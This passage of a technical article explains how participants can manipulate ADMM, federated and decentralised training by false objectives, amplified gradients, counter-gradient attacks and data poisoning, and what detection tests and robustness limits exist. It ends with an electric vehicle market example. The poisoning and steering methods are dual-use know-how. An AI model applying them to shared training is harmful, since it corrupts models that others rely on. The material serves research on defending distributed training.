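# Detecting a strategic participant in ADMM-style optimisation, and whether the tests carry over to federated and decentralised AI training

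## How ADMM and federated training combine the work of many participants

In distributed optimisation, several parties solve one mathematical problem, each holding only part of it. Engineers have proposed it for scheduling power plants across regions with separate operators, and machine-learning researchers use it to train one model on data that stays on many people's phones. Each party, or participant, computes on its own part and reports a result, and a coordinator combines the reports, usually over many rounds. This process assumes honest reports, but a participant with a stake in the outcome can misreport to pull the shared result towards its own interest. Because its part of the problem is private, nobody else can simply repeat its calculations. Researchers, mostly in power systems, have built tests that look for such manipulation in the messages themselves, and most of these tests were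 written for one algorithm, the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). Whether they would still work when the participants train a neural network depends on how much that training has in common with ADMM.

### Consensus ADMM

Let there be $N$ participants. Participant $i$ has a local objective $f_i(x)$, a function of the shared quantities $x$ that it wants to make small. For a power company this might be the cost of running its generators; in training it is the loss, a number that measures how badly a model with parameters $x$ predicts the participant's data. The joint problem is to find

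$$\min_x \; \sum_{i=1}^N f_i(x).$$

A single computer that held every $f_i$ could try to solve this problem directly. Munsing and Moura (2018) explain in *Cybersecurity in Distributed and Fully-Decentralized Optimization* that this is often not possible, because some problems are too large, such as scheduling the charging of millions of electric vehicles, and because market participants do not want to disclose their costs and constraints.

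ADMM, which dates from the mid-1970s, gets round both difficulties. In its consensus form every participant keeps its own copy $x_i$ of the unknowns, and the algorithm forces all the copies to agree with a common vector $z$, the consensus value. The standard account is by Boyd, Parikh and colleagues (2011), in *Distributed Optimization and Statistical Learning via the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers*, who write round $k+1$ as

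$$x_i^{k+1} = \arg\min_{x_i}\Big( f_i(x_i) + (y_i^k)^T(x_i - z^k) + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\|x_i - z^k\|^2 \Big)$$

$$z^{k+1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \Big( x_i^{k+1} + \tfrac{1}{\rho}\, y_i^k \Big)$$

$$y_i^{k+1} = y_i^k + \rho\,(x_i^{k+1} - z^{k+1}).$$

The top line is the local solve. Participant $i$ minimises its own objective plus two terms that tie its answer to the last consensus value, $z^k$. The quadratic term penalises distance from $z^k$, and the penalty parameter $\rho > 0$ sets how heavily. The linear term contains the dual variable $y_i$, a running total of the participant's past disagreement with the consensus value, scaled by $\rho$. Boyd and colleagues liken $y_i$ to a price for disagreeing. A participant whose answers are repeatedly above $z$ accumulates a positive $y_i$, which pushes its next answer down. The middle line is the averaging step, and the last line updates $y_i$.

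After the first round, the dual variables average to zero, so the averaging step is just the mean of the answers. In the lecture slides *Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers*, Boyd describes a round as gathering the $x_i$, averaging them, sending the average back, and letting each participant update its $y_i$ and $x_i$ locally. A participant therefore has to send only $x_i$. The coordinator knows every answer and every consensus value, so it can compute all the dual variables itself.

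### Three participants, run honestly

Suppose three participants must agree on one number. Their objectives are $f_i(x) = \tfrac12 (x - m_i)^2$ with $m = 0, 2, 4$, so each participant's objective is smallest at its own $m_i$. The sum of the objectives is smallest at the mean, 2. In this example, $\rho = 1$, and $z$ and all the $y_i$ start at 0. Setting the derivative in the local solve to zero gives $x_i = (m_i + z - y_i)/2$, and the run goes as follows.

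| Round | Answers $x_i$ | Consensus value $z$ | Gaps $x_i - z$ | Dual variables $y_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.5 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | −1.5, 0, 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5, 1.75, 2 | 1.75 | −0.25, 0, 0.25 | −1.75, 0, 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.75, 1.875, 2 | 1.875 | −0.125, 0, 0.125 | −1.875, 0, 1.875 |

The consensus value closes half of its remaining distance to 2 in every round, and the dual variables approach −2, 0 and 2. At $x = 2$, the participant with $m = 4$ still has a slope of −2, so it would gain by moving the number up, but its dual variable of 2 exactly cancels that slope. The signs are reversed for the participant with $m = 0$.

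The coordinator uses two quantities to decide when to stop. The primal residual is the gap between the participants' answers and the consensus value. The dual residual is the change in the consensus value since the previous round, multiplied by $\rho$. In the example, the largest gap is 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and the dual residual happens to take the same values. Boyd and colleagues stop the algorithm once the norms of both residuals fall below chosen tolerances, with a relative tolerance of perhaps $10^{-3}$ or $10^{-4}$. If the coordinator here stops when neither the largest gap nor the dual residual exceeds 0.01, the run ends in round 8 at $z \approx 1.992$. With honest participants and convex objectives, small residuals imply a total cost close to the minimum. If a participant sends a false report, both residuals can shrink to zero at a wrong answer.

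The choice of $\rho$ trades one residual against the other. In the example, each round multiplies the distance of $z$ from 2 by $\rho/(1+\rho)$ and the disagreement among the participants by $1/(1+\rho)$. With $\rho = 9$, the first answers are 0, 0.2 and 0.4. They nearly agree, but on a value far from 2, and the error then shrinks by only a tenth per round. With $\rho = 1/9$, the first consensus value is already 1.8, but the participants' answers are 0, 1.8 and 3.6 and converge slowly. At $\rho = 1$, both factors are one half. Such formulas are not available for real problems, and Boyd and colleagues give a rule of thumb for adjusting $\rho$ during the run, which doubles $\rho$ when the primal residual is more than ten times the dual residual and halves it when the dual residual is more than ten times the primal.

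ADMM's convergence guarantee applies only to convex problems. A function is convex if it curves upwards like a bowl, so a search cannot get trapped in a local dip. If all the $f_i$ are convex and some mild technical conditions hold, both residuals go to zero and the total cost approaches its minimum, however the data is divided. ADMM typically reaches modest accuracy within a few tens of rounds. One of Boyd's examples trains a classifier on 400 points split among 20 groups in the worst possible way, with only positive or only negative examples in each group. *Detecting Shared Data Manipulation in Distributed Optimization Algorithms* (Alkhraijah, Harris and colleagues, 2023) studies optimal power flow, the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that respect the physics of the grid. The full problem is not convex, but the paper reports that ADMM still often converges to good solutions.

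Problems in electricity markets often take a form closely related to consensus, called the exchange problem. Each participant chooses its own amount $x_i$, rather than agreeing on a common value, and the amounts must sum to zero. An amount is positive for what a participant receives and negative for what it contributes. All participants share one dual variable, which acts as a market price and is updated by $y^{k+1} = y^k + \rho\,\bar{x}^{k+1}$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average imbalance. Excess demand raises the price and excess supply lowers it. Boyd's slides apply this to ten devices on a small grid, including three generators, a battery and an electric vehicle charger.

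### Federated averaging

Neural networks have far too many parameters, and too irregular a loss, for a participant to solve its local problem exactly in each round. Training instead proceeds by gradient descent: compute the slope of the loss at the current parameters, take a small step downhill, repeat. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, adapted this to data scattered over mobile phones and named the approach federated learning. In each round of their algorithm, federated averaging, a server picks a random fraction of the participants and sends them the current parameters $w_t$. Each chosen participant $k$ takes a number of gradient steps on its own data,

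$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla F_k(w),$$

where $F_k$ is the average loss on its data (in practice on a small batch at a time) and $\eta$ is the step size. It returns the resulting $w_{t+1}^k$, and the server forms the weighted average

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k,$$

in which $n_k$ is the number of examples that participant $k$ holds and $n$ the total. The data itself never goes to the server, which presumably has to take $n_k$ on trust as well. Phones have slow and intermittent connections but plenty of idle computing power, so the point of taking several local steps is to save rounds. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with a single gradient step per round.

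"Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data" acknowledges that, for non-convex losses, the average of two good models can be arbitrarily bad. It reports an experiment with pairs of small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples. The averaged network performed badly when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either parent. Federated averaging starts every participant from the same $w_t$ in each round, as in the successful case. The evidence that this works is empirical, and there is no guarantee of the kind ADMM has.

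Munsing and Moura remark that consensus ADMM generalises gradient training on small batches. The two methods are similar, but the three-participant example shows that in federated averaging the participants' models need not converge to one another. Suppose the same three participants hold equal amounts of data and take one gradient step per round with $\eta = \tfrac12$, starting from 0. The server's average runs 1, 1.5, 1.75, exactly as under ADMM. But in round 2 the participants return 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, where under ADMM they returned 1, 1.5 and 2, and their models never get closer together. Even when the average has reached 2, the three honest participants still return 1, 2 and 3. Federated averaging has no dual variable to offset the differences between their objectives, so the disagreement is permanent and only cancels in the average. It arises because the participants hold different data,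 which McMahan and colleagues treat as a defining property of the setting, since one person's phone does not hold a representative sample of everyone's data.

### Training without a coordinator

Decentralised gradient descent removes the server. *On the convergence of decentralized gradient descent with diminishing stepsize, revisited*, a 2022 paper, credits the algorithm to Nedić and Ozdaglar, and Larsson and Michelusi (2025), in *Unified Analysis of Decentralized Gradient Descent*, still call it a workhorse of decentralised machine learning. The participants form a network and each talks only to its neighbours. In the notation of Yuan, Ling and Yin (2013), in *On the Convergence of Decentralized Gradient Descent*, participant $i$ updates its parameters by

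$$x_i(k+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(k) - \alpha\, \nabla f_i(x_i(k)).$$

The sum is a weighted average over the participant and its neighbours, with $w_{ij} = 0$ for any participant it receives nothing from. The last term is a gradient step of size $\alpha$ on the participant's own data. Larsson and Michelusi treat federated learning as the special case in which every participant exchanges information with every other, since the server only does the averaging.

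With a fixed step size $\alpha$, the participants end up near the optimum but not at it. Yuan and colleagues proved that, for convex objectives, the error falls to a level proportional to $\alpha$. If the three participants in the example all hear one another with equal weights and use $\alpha = 0.1$, they settle at about 1.82, 2 and 2.18. Their mean is the optimum, but the two outer participants remain biased towards their own preferences even though they are honest.

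### What each party can see

| Algorithm | A participant sends | The coordinator sees | What stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus ADMM | its answer $x_i$ | all answers and $z$, hence all the $y_i$ | the local objective and constraints |
| Federated averaging | its trained parameters, or their change since the start of the round | every update, unless the protocol hides single updates | the data and the local computation |
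| Decentralised gradient descent | its current parameters, to its neighbours | there is no coordinator; neighbours see one another's parameters | the data and the gradients |

Munsing and Moura point out that an ADMM coordinator can check whether an answer respects publicly known limits, but cannot verify that it solves the participant's private problem. A federated learning server may have less information. It can average updates without knowing who sent them, so McMahan and colleagues suggest that participants could send updates through an anonymising network, and they discuss cryptographic methods as a further protection. With either measure, the server would have no record of one participant's successive messages. Participants in a decentralised network see even less, because a neighbour can work out another participant's gradient only if it also sees everything that participant averaged.

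### Strategic and Byzantine participants

Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, for any reason, including malice, hacking and broken hardware. Plain averaging does not protect against this. If the participant with $m = 4$ reports one million in the first round of the example, the consensus value jumps to about 333,334.

A strategic participant stands to gain from the result, so it normally wants the run to finish. In work on power grids, Alkhraijah and colleagues note that large errors can stop ADMM from converging, which amounts to a denial-of-service attack, whereas quietly steering it to a chosen suboptimal point takes deliberate manipulation. A company might attempt this to raise its profit by changing the output of its own generators. In machine learning, *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (Chen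 and Wang, 2026) considers participants who inflate their gradients so that the final model fits their own data better. It also counts a firm as strategic if it adds noise to its gradients to spoil its competitors' models. This is a borderline case, because such a firm is self-interested but does not need the training to go well.

### Private and assigned data

Boyd and colleagues mention splitting a training set among many processors either because the data is too large for one machine or because it was collected in different places. The difference matters a great deal for checking the participants. In the first case, the data is assigned. The coordinator can hand it out, knows what each participant received, and could in principle repeat any participant's computation. In the second, the data is private. Only the participant ever sees it, so an odd update may simply reflect odd data.

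Joint training today uses both private and assigned data. Hospitals or competing firms that train a model together normally keep their records private, and Chen and Wang assume private datasets that may differ between participants. Open networks, in which outsiders lend computers over the internet to train a language model, can work with assigned data. In 2025, the company Prime Intellect trained its 32-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-2 with the help of such contributors.

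## How a false report moves the result, and why a consistent one leaves no trace

In the honest run of the three-participant example, the consensus value converges to 2. The participant with $m = 4$ would prefer 4, because its objective $\tfrac12(x-4)^2$ is 2 at $x = 2$ and 0 at $x = 4$. It can move the consensus value towards 4 in several ways, some much easier to detect than others.

### Claiming a false objective

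Suppose the third participant follows every step of ADMM but uses the wrong objective. It acts as if its $m$ were 10, solves each local problem exactly for $\tfrac12(x-10)^2$, and sends the solutions. The other two stay honest. As before, $\rho = 1$ and the run starts at 0.

| Round | Answers $x_i$ | Consensus value $z$ | Gaps $x_i - z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 5 | 2 | −2, −1, 3 |
| 2 | 2, 2.5, 4.5 | 3 | −1, −0.5, 1.5 |
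| 3 | 3, 3.25, 4.25 | 3.5 | −0.5, −0.25, 0.75 |
| 4 | 3.5, 3.625, 4.125 | 3.75 | −0.25, −0.125, 0.375 |

The consensus value approaches 4, the mean of 0, 2 and 10. The participant chose 10 to get this result, by solving $(0 + 2 + m)/3 = 4$. Its true cost falls from 2 to 0. The true cost rises from 2 to 8 for the participant with $m = 0$ and from 0 to 2 for the one with $m = 2$, so the total rises from 4 to 10.

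The residuals look normal because the largest gap and the dual residual both halve in every round, as they do in the honest run. With the same tolerance of 0.01, the coordinator stops in round 10 instead of round 8, at $z \approx 3.996$, and has no reason to find the two extra rounds suspicious.

The lie does not have to be precise either. Any claimed $m$ between 4 and 16 leaves the participant better off than an honest report would, so the participant needs only a rough idea of what the others want. In an electricity market that repeats much the same calculation every day, it might get that from the previous day's result.

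### Sending a constant answer

A participant can also skip the calculation and send 4 in every round. The consensus value $z$ then goes through 1.67, 2.61, 3.16 and 3.48, and also converges to 4. The honest participants' dual variables keep growing until their answers agree with $z$. Since $z$ is the average of those answers and a fixed 4, they can agree only at 4. The distance to 4 eventually shrinks by a third per round, so this run converges more slowly than the honest one.

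Decentralised gradient descent has the same weakness. In *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016) proved that a single participant that never changes its value draws all the others to that value, provided that its messages reach everyone, directly or through others, and that the step size shrinks towards zero. As the steps shrink, the honest participants' own gradients affect their values less, while averaging keeps pulling them towards the fixed value. Sundaram and Gharesifard consider it plausible that a suitable mechanism could detect such simple behaviour.

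ADMM's messages show what such a mechanism could look for. When participant $i$ solves its local problem honestly, the slope of its objective at its answer must balance the other two terms:

$$\nabla f_i(x_i^{k+1}) = -\,y_i^k - \rho\,(x_i^{k+1} - z^k).$$

The coordinator knows everything on the right-hand side, so it can compute the slope that each answer implies. For the participant that pretends $m = 10$, the implied slopes in the first three rounds are −5 at 5, −5.5 at 4.5 and −5.75 at 4.25. These all lie on the line $x - 10$, as they should for the objective it claims. For the participant that always sends 4, the implied slopes at 4 are −4, −4.67 and −5.11, but a smooth function has only one slope at any point.

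Even a constant answer does not prove cheating. A participant that honestly minimised $6|x - 4|$ would send 4 every time, because the function has a sharp corner at 4, where any slope between −6 and 6 is admissible. So would a participant with a physical limit that allows only the value 4. Whether a constant answer is suspicious therefore depends on which objectives the coordinator considers plausible.

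### Amplifying a gradient

In gradient training, a participant can multiply its true gradient by a factor $a > 1$ before using or reporting it. Chen and Wang work out the effect when $N$ participants estimate a common mean. Participant $j$ has data with mean $\mu_j$, its objective is the expected squared distance of the estimate $\theta$ from $\mu_j$, and its gradient is $2(\theta - \mu_j)$. If all participants are honest, the result is $\mu$, the average of all the $\mu_j$.

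If participant $i$ amplifies and the rest are honest, the process comes to rest where the reported gradients cancel:

$$a(\theta' - \mu_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} (\theta' - \mu_j) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta' = \frac{N\mu + (a-1)\mu_i}{a + N - 1}.$$

Subtracting $\mu_i$ and $\mu$ in turn gives

$$\theta' - \mu_i = \frac{N}{a+N-1}\,(\mu - \mu_i), \qquad \theta' - \mu = \frac{a-1}{a+N-1}\,(\mu_i - \mu).$$

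The cheater's squared error becomes $\left(\frac{N}{a+N-1}\right)^2$ times what it was. The global error, averaged over all participants, grows by the squared distance between $\theta'$ and $\mu$, which is $\left(\frac{a-1}{a+N-1}\right)^2 \|\mu - \mu_i\|^2$. With ten participants and $a = 5$, the cheater's squared error falls to about 0.51 of its honest level, and the global error rises by about 0.08 times the squared distance between $\mu_i$ and $\mu$. Chen and Wang prove this for decentralised gradient descent with noisy gradients and shrinking steps, where the two expressions are the limits after many rounds.

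Amplification gives a participant less control over the result than a false objective does. In the running example, $a = 4$ moves the result from 2 to 3, and no factor, however large, moves it all the way to 4. But the participant doesn't need to know anything about the others, and it can't overshoot its own optimum.

An amplified gradient is also the exact gradient of another objective that an honest participant could have. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four participants. The first has the objective $x^2$ and should send the gradient $2x$, but it sends $6x$, as if its objective were $3x^2$. The common optimum moves from 1.25 to about 0.94. The first participant's loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88, and the loss of the third, whose objective is $3(x-2)^2 + 2$, rises from 3.69 to 5.39. The third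 participant's honest objective also has the coefficient 3, so a server that flagged the first participant's gradients as too steep would have to flag the third's as well.

Chakarov and colleagues stress that each participant in this example cares only about its own accuracy, not about beating the others, and that unequal data alone makes cheating worthwhile. In a one-round version of mean estimation, they find that a participant gains by exaggerating when its mean is far enough from the common one relative to the sampling noise. When everyone may exaggerate and there are many participants, the equilibrium estimate is biased and noisier, and every participant has a higher error. Like Chen and Wang, they propose payments to remove the incentive to cheat.

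Under federated averaging, a participant may not need to alter its gradient, because it can instead overstate $n_k$, the example count that determines its weight in the average. If all participants hold equal amounts of data and take one gradient step per round, claiming five times as many examples has the same effect on the final result as $a = 5$.

### Why the messages cannot expose a consistent lie

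The false objective with $m = 10$ left no trace because a participant whose $m$ really was 10 would have sent the same numbers. Sundaram and Gharesifard used this observation to prove that if an algorithm of this kind always finds the optimum when everyone is honest, a single participant can make all the others converge to any value it chooses without being detected. The theorem assumes that each participant's objective can be any convex function with bounded slopes.

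The proof works by substitution. Let participant $N$ want the result $\bar{x}$. It adds up the slopes of all the other objectives at $\bar{x}$ and picks a convex function $\bar{f}_N$ whose slope there is the exact opposite:

$$\nabla \bar{f}_N(\bar{x}) = -\sum_{i \neq N} \nabla f_i(\bar{x}).$$

The slopes now sum to zero at $\bar{x}$, so $\bar{x}$ minimises the sum of $\bar{f}_N$ and the others' objectives. The participant runs the algorithm faithfully with $\bar{f}_N$ as its objective. An honest participant could have had this objective, and would then have sent the same messages. The algorithm must find the optimum in that honest case, so it must also produce $\bar{x}$ here.

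In the running example, the honest slopes at 4 are $4 - 0$ and $4 - 2$, which add up to 6. The third participant needs a slope of −6 at 4, and $\tfrac12(x-10)^2$ has it. To drag the result to 100 it would claim $m = 298$. (Quadratics do not have bounded slopes, so strictly the theorem covers versions that flatten into straight lines far out. The substitution is the same.)

The theorem is a statement about algorithms, and its attacker is very well informed, since it may know everybody's private objective. One might hope that ignorance protects the honest participants in practice. It does not protect them much in gradient-based training, according to Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*. A participant there sees the shared model before and after each step of size $\eta$. From the change it can recover the sum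 of all the other participants' gradients in the previous round:

$$\sum_{i \neq s} g_i^{t-1} = \frac{z^{t-1} - z^t}{\eta} - g_s^{t-1},$$

where $z^t$ is the shared model in round $t$ and $g_s$ is its own report. It then sends whatever gradient would carry the model to its target if the others repeated themselves. They call this the counter-gradient attack. For convex, smooth losses, a squared penalty on distance from the shared model and small enough steps, they prove that the shared model converges to the attacker's target. The attacker needs to know the step sizes, the shared models and what it wants.

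Researchers who build defences accept this limit. Munsing and Moura, whose detection method for ADMM targets injected noise, list a modified objective as a possible attack but set it aside. They note that the resulting problem is hard to distinguish from one in which consumers have different preferences, and conclude that prevention depends on designing the right incentives. In *Scalable Distributed Optimization of Multi-Dimensional Functions Despite Byzantine Adversaries*, Kuwaranancharoen, Xin and Sundaram (2024) try to minimise the sum of the honest participants' objectives instead of everyone's. Even this problem can't be solved exactly in the worst case, because a Byzantine participant can change its function and otherwise follow the algorithm, so they aim for a region around the honest optimum.

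The theorem still allows a defence that gives up on always finding the optimum. Sundaram and Gharesifard propose that each participant discard the most extreme values it receives from its neighbours. If the network is well enough connected, the honest participants then end up somewhere between their own individual optima, whatever the others do. But this can miss the joint optimum. Suppose there are three honest participants whose individual optima are 0, 0 and 6. Their joint optimum is 2, but a coordinator that discarded the highest and lowest values would settle on 0 and ignore the third participant entirely.

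### What lifts the limit

The substitution works because the coordinator has to accept any convex objective as plausible. It becomes less effective when the coordinator already knows something about the objectives.

One kind of knowledge is that the honest objectives overlap. Let at most $F$ of the $N$ participants be Byzantine, with $N > 2F$. Gupta and Vaidya (2020), in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, say that the objectives have 2F-redundancy (they write $t$ for $F$) if, for any two groups $S_1$ and $S_2$ of $N - 2F$ participants,

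$$\emptyset \neq \bigcap_{i \in S_1} \arg\min_x f_i(x) \;=\; \bigcap_{i \in S_2} \arg\min_x f_i(x).$$

This means that the members of any such group share at least one minimum, and every such group has the same set of shared minima. Gupta and Vaidya prove that, for convex, differentiable objectives, an algorithm can recover the honest participants' exact optimum despite up to $F$ Byzantine participants if and only if this condition holds.

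The "only if" half uses the substitution again. When the coordinator receives a full description of $N$ objectives, its output must minimise the whole sum if all of them are true, and the sum without objective 1 if participant 1 is lying. The coordinator cannot tell these cases apart, so the same output must minimise both sums. Both sums have zero slope there, so their difference, objective 1, does too. The same argument applies to every other participant, so all the objectives must have a minimum at the same point.

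This condition is severe. With three participants and one possible liar, $N - 2F = 1$, so each honest participant alone must already determine the answer. If two participants have $m = 2$ and a third claims 10, the coordinator can safely choose 2. If the values are 0, 2 and 4, it has no basis for choosing among them. With redundancy, the coordinator doesn't have to judge between honest participants who want different things, but honest participants in a market nearly always want different things.

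Training can come closer to 2F-redundancy. The condition holds trivially when all participants draw their data from the same distribution, according to *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021). It can also hold for unequal data, as long as the data of any $N - 2F$ honest participants is enough to solve the whole learning problem. Exact redundancy is still fragile, because noise moves the minima apart. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) therefore requires only an output within a distance $\epsilon$ of the honest optimum. A deterministic algorithm can achieve this if and only if the objectives are approximately redundant, according to *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021).

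Public bounds on the objectives help by limiting how far a lie can move the result. Munsing and Moura suggest that when an answer breaks publicly known limits, the coordinator can move it to the nearest point that respects them. This does not correct a lie within the limits. If everyone knew that the objectives in the running example had the form $\tfrac12(x-m)^2$ with $m$ between 0 and 5, the third participant's best lie would be $m = 5$, and the result would be about 2.33 instead of 4.

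A bound on slopes has a similar effect. The two honest slopes in the example add up to $2x - 2$, and the liar can move the result only to points where its own slope can cancel that sum. If the coordinator knows that no slope exceeds 6 in size, the liar can still move the result to 4. If the limit is 3, it can move the result no further than 2.5. Sundaram and Gharesifard's theorem assumes that each slope is bounded, but the attacker can choose a bound as large as it needs.

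Farhadkhani and colleagues tested such a cap on handwritten digits, in a version of federated learning that lets every participant keep a local model and adds a penalty for its distance from the shared one. One strategic participant used the counter-gradient attack against ten honest ones with 6,000 images each, aiming for a model that reads every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attack succeeded when the penalty was on the squared distance and failed when it was on the plain distance. The gradient of a squared distance can be arbitrarily large, whereas the gradient of a plain distance has a fixed maximum length, so the server can ignore anything longer, although this cap does not identify who is lying.

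Knowing the participant's objective helps the coordinator most. If the coordinator assigned the training data, it knows which loss the participant should be minimising, and an honest participant could not have had a substitute function.

### In training, choosing the data is choosing the objective

A participant in federated learning can change its objective by changing its data, because its objective is its loss on that data. It can then compute every gradient honestly. Suppose the third participant in the example holds records that are all close to 4, and its loss is half the average squared distance from them. If it replaces half of the records with 16s, their mean becomes 10 and its gradient becomes $x - 10$. This is the gradient of the earlier false objective, now computed from an actual dataset.

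Security researchers distinguish false training data, which they call data poisoning, from false gradients. Many regard data poisoning as the more realistic and the milder threat, because a participant that must compute its gradients from some dataset cannot send arbitrary ones. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that when the losses are convex, this restriction barely limits a patient attacker. Their theorem covers penalty-based federated learning with a constant step size, and it assumes that a participant who supplies enough data consistent with a preferred model will get a local model close to it. Under these conditions, a participant can steer the shared model to a target by sending gradients that converge if and only if it can steer the model arbitrarily close to that target by choosing a dataset.

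The proof of the harder direction converts false gradients into labelled training examples in two steps. First, the false gradients approach a limit, and because the gradient a participant reports depends on the distance between its local model and the shared one, the participant could produce nearly the same limit by keeping a particular local model fixed. Second, the participant labels a large number of inputs with that model's answers. Ordinary training on these examples recovers the model and its effect on the shared result.

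For linear regression, a single invented data point is enough. Its input grows in proportion to the number of participants and its label with the square of that number, so basic outlier detection could flag it. But the attacker can spread the same effect over many points with inputs of ordinary size. This takes roughly as many points as the square of the number of participants.

Data poisoning is also harder to catch than a false gradient. As Farhadkhani and colleagues note, the strategic participant can hand over its entire dataset and prove that it carried out every step as instructed, so it would pass a check of the computation.

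The theorem does not cover deep neural networks. Many different settings of a network's parameters compute the same function, for instance after swapping two neurons, so the data cannot determine a single preferred model. The theorem essentially covers only the last layer, when the other layers stay fixed after earlier training. Farhadkhani and colleagues successfully attacked the last layer of an image classifier in this way.

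Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) went on to attack full networks in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*. They started from a malicious gradient and searched for images whose true gradient came as close to it as possible. The match is imperfect because a small colour image has 3,072 adjustable numbers, far fewer than a typical network has parameters. So poisoned images did less damage overall than freely chosen gradients, but in the worst case they did as much. Poisoning as little as 1% of the data could reduce a network's accuracy to the level of guessing.

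That experiment is weaker evidence about strategic participants than it might seem, because the attackers wanted to wreck the model, which is easier than steering it to a chosen result. They also crafted new images in every round, with the current model in view. A participant that has to commit to one dataset at the start has less freedom, and on some measures much less. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) compares arbitrary messages with poisoned data by how well the trained model does on new data. It proves that arbitrary messages can do strictly more harm, for convex losses and a defence that is optimal against both threats in fitting the training data. In its worst case, the Byzantine participants watch the honest messages and switch to a huge value as soon as one honest example changes. A poisoner cannot react like this, because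 it fixed its data beforehand. Forcing a liar to be consistent can therefore reduce the harm it does, even though it can still move the optimum.

How far a false report can move the optimum depends on how much the honest participants differ. Farhadkhani and colleagues use their equivalence to show that if $F$ of $N$ participants poison their data, no learning algorithm in their setting can guarantee a shared model closer to the honest average than $F/(N-F)$ times the largest distance between two honest participants' preferred models. If one participant in ten is a poisoner, this limit is a ninth of that distance.

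In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion for a wider class of losses, including some non-convex ones. They show that the unavoidable error is proportional to $\frac{F}{N}\,\zeta^2$, where $\zeta^2$ bounds the average squared difference between an honest participant's gradient and the honest mean. Doubling the share of cheaters doubles the error, and doubling the spread of the honest gradients quadruples it. This limit applies even when the cheaters can only change their data, and a robust algorithm can match it even when they can send anything. If the honest participants have identical data, the term is zero, which is the redundant case again.

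### When an unusual objective is a lie

If the third participant's $m$ really is 10, every number in the table at the start of this section is correct and 4 is the right answer. The total true cost is then 28 at 4 and 34 at 2. A coordinator that distrusted the outlier and held the result at 2 would add 6 to the total cost, the same amount that the lie adds when the true $m$ is 4. Treating unusual participants as suspects is therefore safer only if the coordinator has some reason to think that false reports are more common than unusual but true ones.

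What counts as a lie also varies with the subject. An auditor with access to a power company's contracts could compare its actual fuel costs with the objective it claimed. A hospital that treats a rare disease will send unusual updates, even though its records come from real patients. In both cases, facts outside the messages determine whether the claim is true.

Content moderation is much harder because honest users disagree about which words are abusive. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that a strategic user can always claim that its data is honest. They argue that discarding such data as an outlier may be unethical, because it amounts to rejecting the views of minorities. A user who wants 4 can still lie by reporting 10, but only that user knows what it wants.

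A participant can also influence the result without inventing any data. A firm might send only the genuine records that favour the model it wants, or collect far more of them than of any other kind. Every record would pass an audit, but the firm would still have chosen its objective to get that model. Whether this is cheating depends on what the participants agreed to supply. If the rule was to send a random sample of their records, the firm broke it, and an auditor with access to the full archive could show that. If there was no rule, it is hard to say what the firm did wrong. Farhadkhani and colleagues recommend training only on data that carries a cryptographic signature from a known source. An auditor can use the signature to find out whom to ask about a record, but it is not evidence that the record is true or that the selection was fair.

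## The influence test built for electric vehicle aggregators

An electric vehicle aggregator is a company that manages the charging of many people's cars and buys the electricity for them. Several aggregators in one market could all pay less by coordinating their purchases, but each would pay even less if the others adjusted their purchases to suit it. In *Catching Cheats*, Perez-Diaz, Gerding and McGroarty (2020) designed an ADMM scheme for this coordination, worked out how one aggregator could cheat, and built a test to detect the cheating.

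The paper that introduced this test presents itself as the first study of strategic manipulation of ADMM by a participant. Earlier security research on ADMM was mostly about outsiders who take over a participant's computer and inject noise. But a 2017 paper by Zheng and colleagues, cited in *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms* (Zhong and Angeli, 2025), had already added payments to ADMM to encourage truthful reports. Researchers were therefore already concerned about self-interested participants, though the attacks and the test may be new.

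### Buying power for the night

The aggregators buy in a day-ahead market, which runs a separate auction for each hour of the next day. All buyers in an hour pay the same price, so extra demand raises that price for everyone. The fleets in the study are large enough for this to matter, since 150,000 cars charging at 3.7 kilowatts each can draw 555 megawatts. The cars arrive home between 7 and 11 in the evening and leave between 6 and 10 in the morning, so an aggregator has some freedom over when to charge them.

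Because the price depends on everyone's purchases, an aggregator cannot find the best schedule by looking only at its own cars. In the ADMM scheme, each aggregator therefore proposes a schedule for every aggregator, including itself. Let $x_{ij,t}$ be the energy that aggregator $i$ proposes for aggregator $j$ in hour $t$, and let $P_t$ be the price as a function of total purchases. Aggregator $i$'s local objective is its own electricity bill,

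$$f_i = \sum_t x_{ii,t}\; P_t\Big(\sum_j x_{ij,t}\Big).$$

Each aggregator proposes charging schedules for its own fleet and for the others. Its proposal for itself must also charge its cars in time, but its local problem sets no such condition on its proposals for the other fleets because it does not know what they need. The coordinator averages the proposals as in ordinary consensus ADMM, and the run continues until all the aggregators propose nearly the same schedules. With a well-chosen penalty parameter, this took about 50 rounds for two aggregators and 80 for ten.

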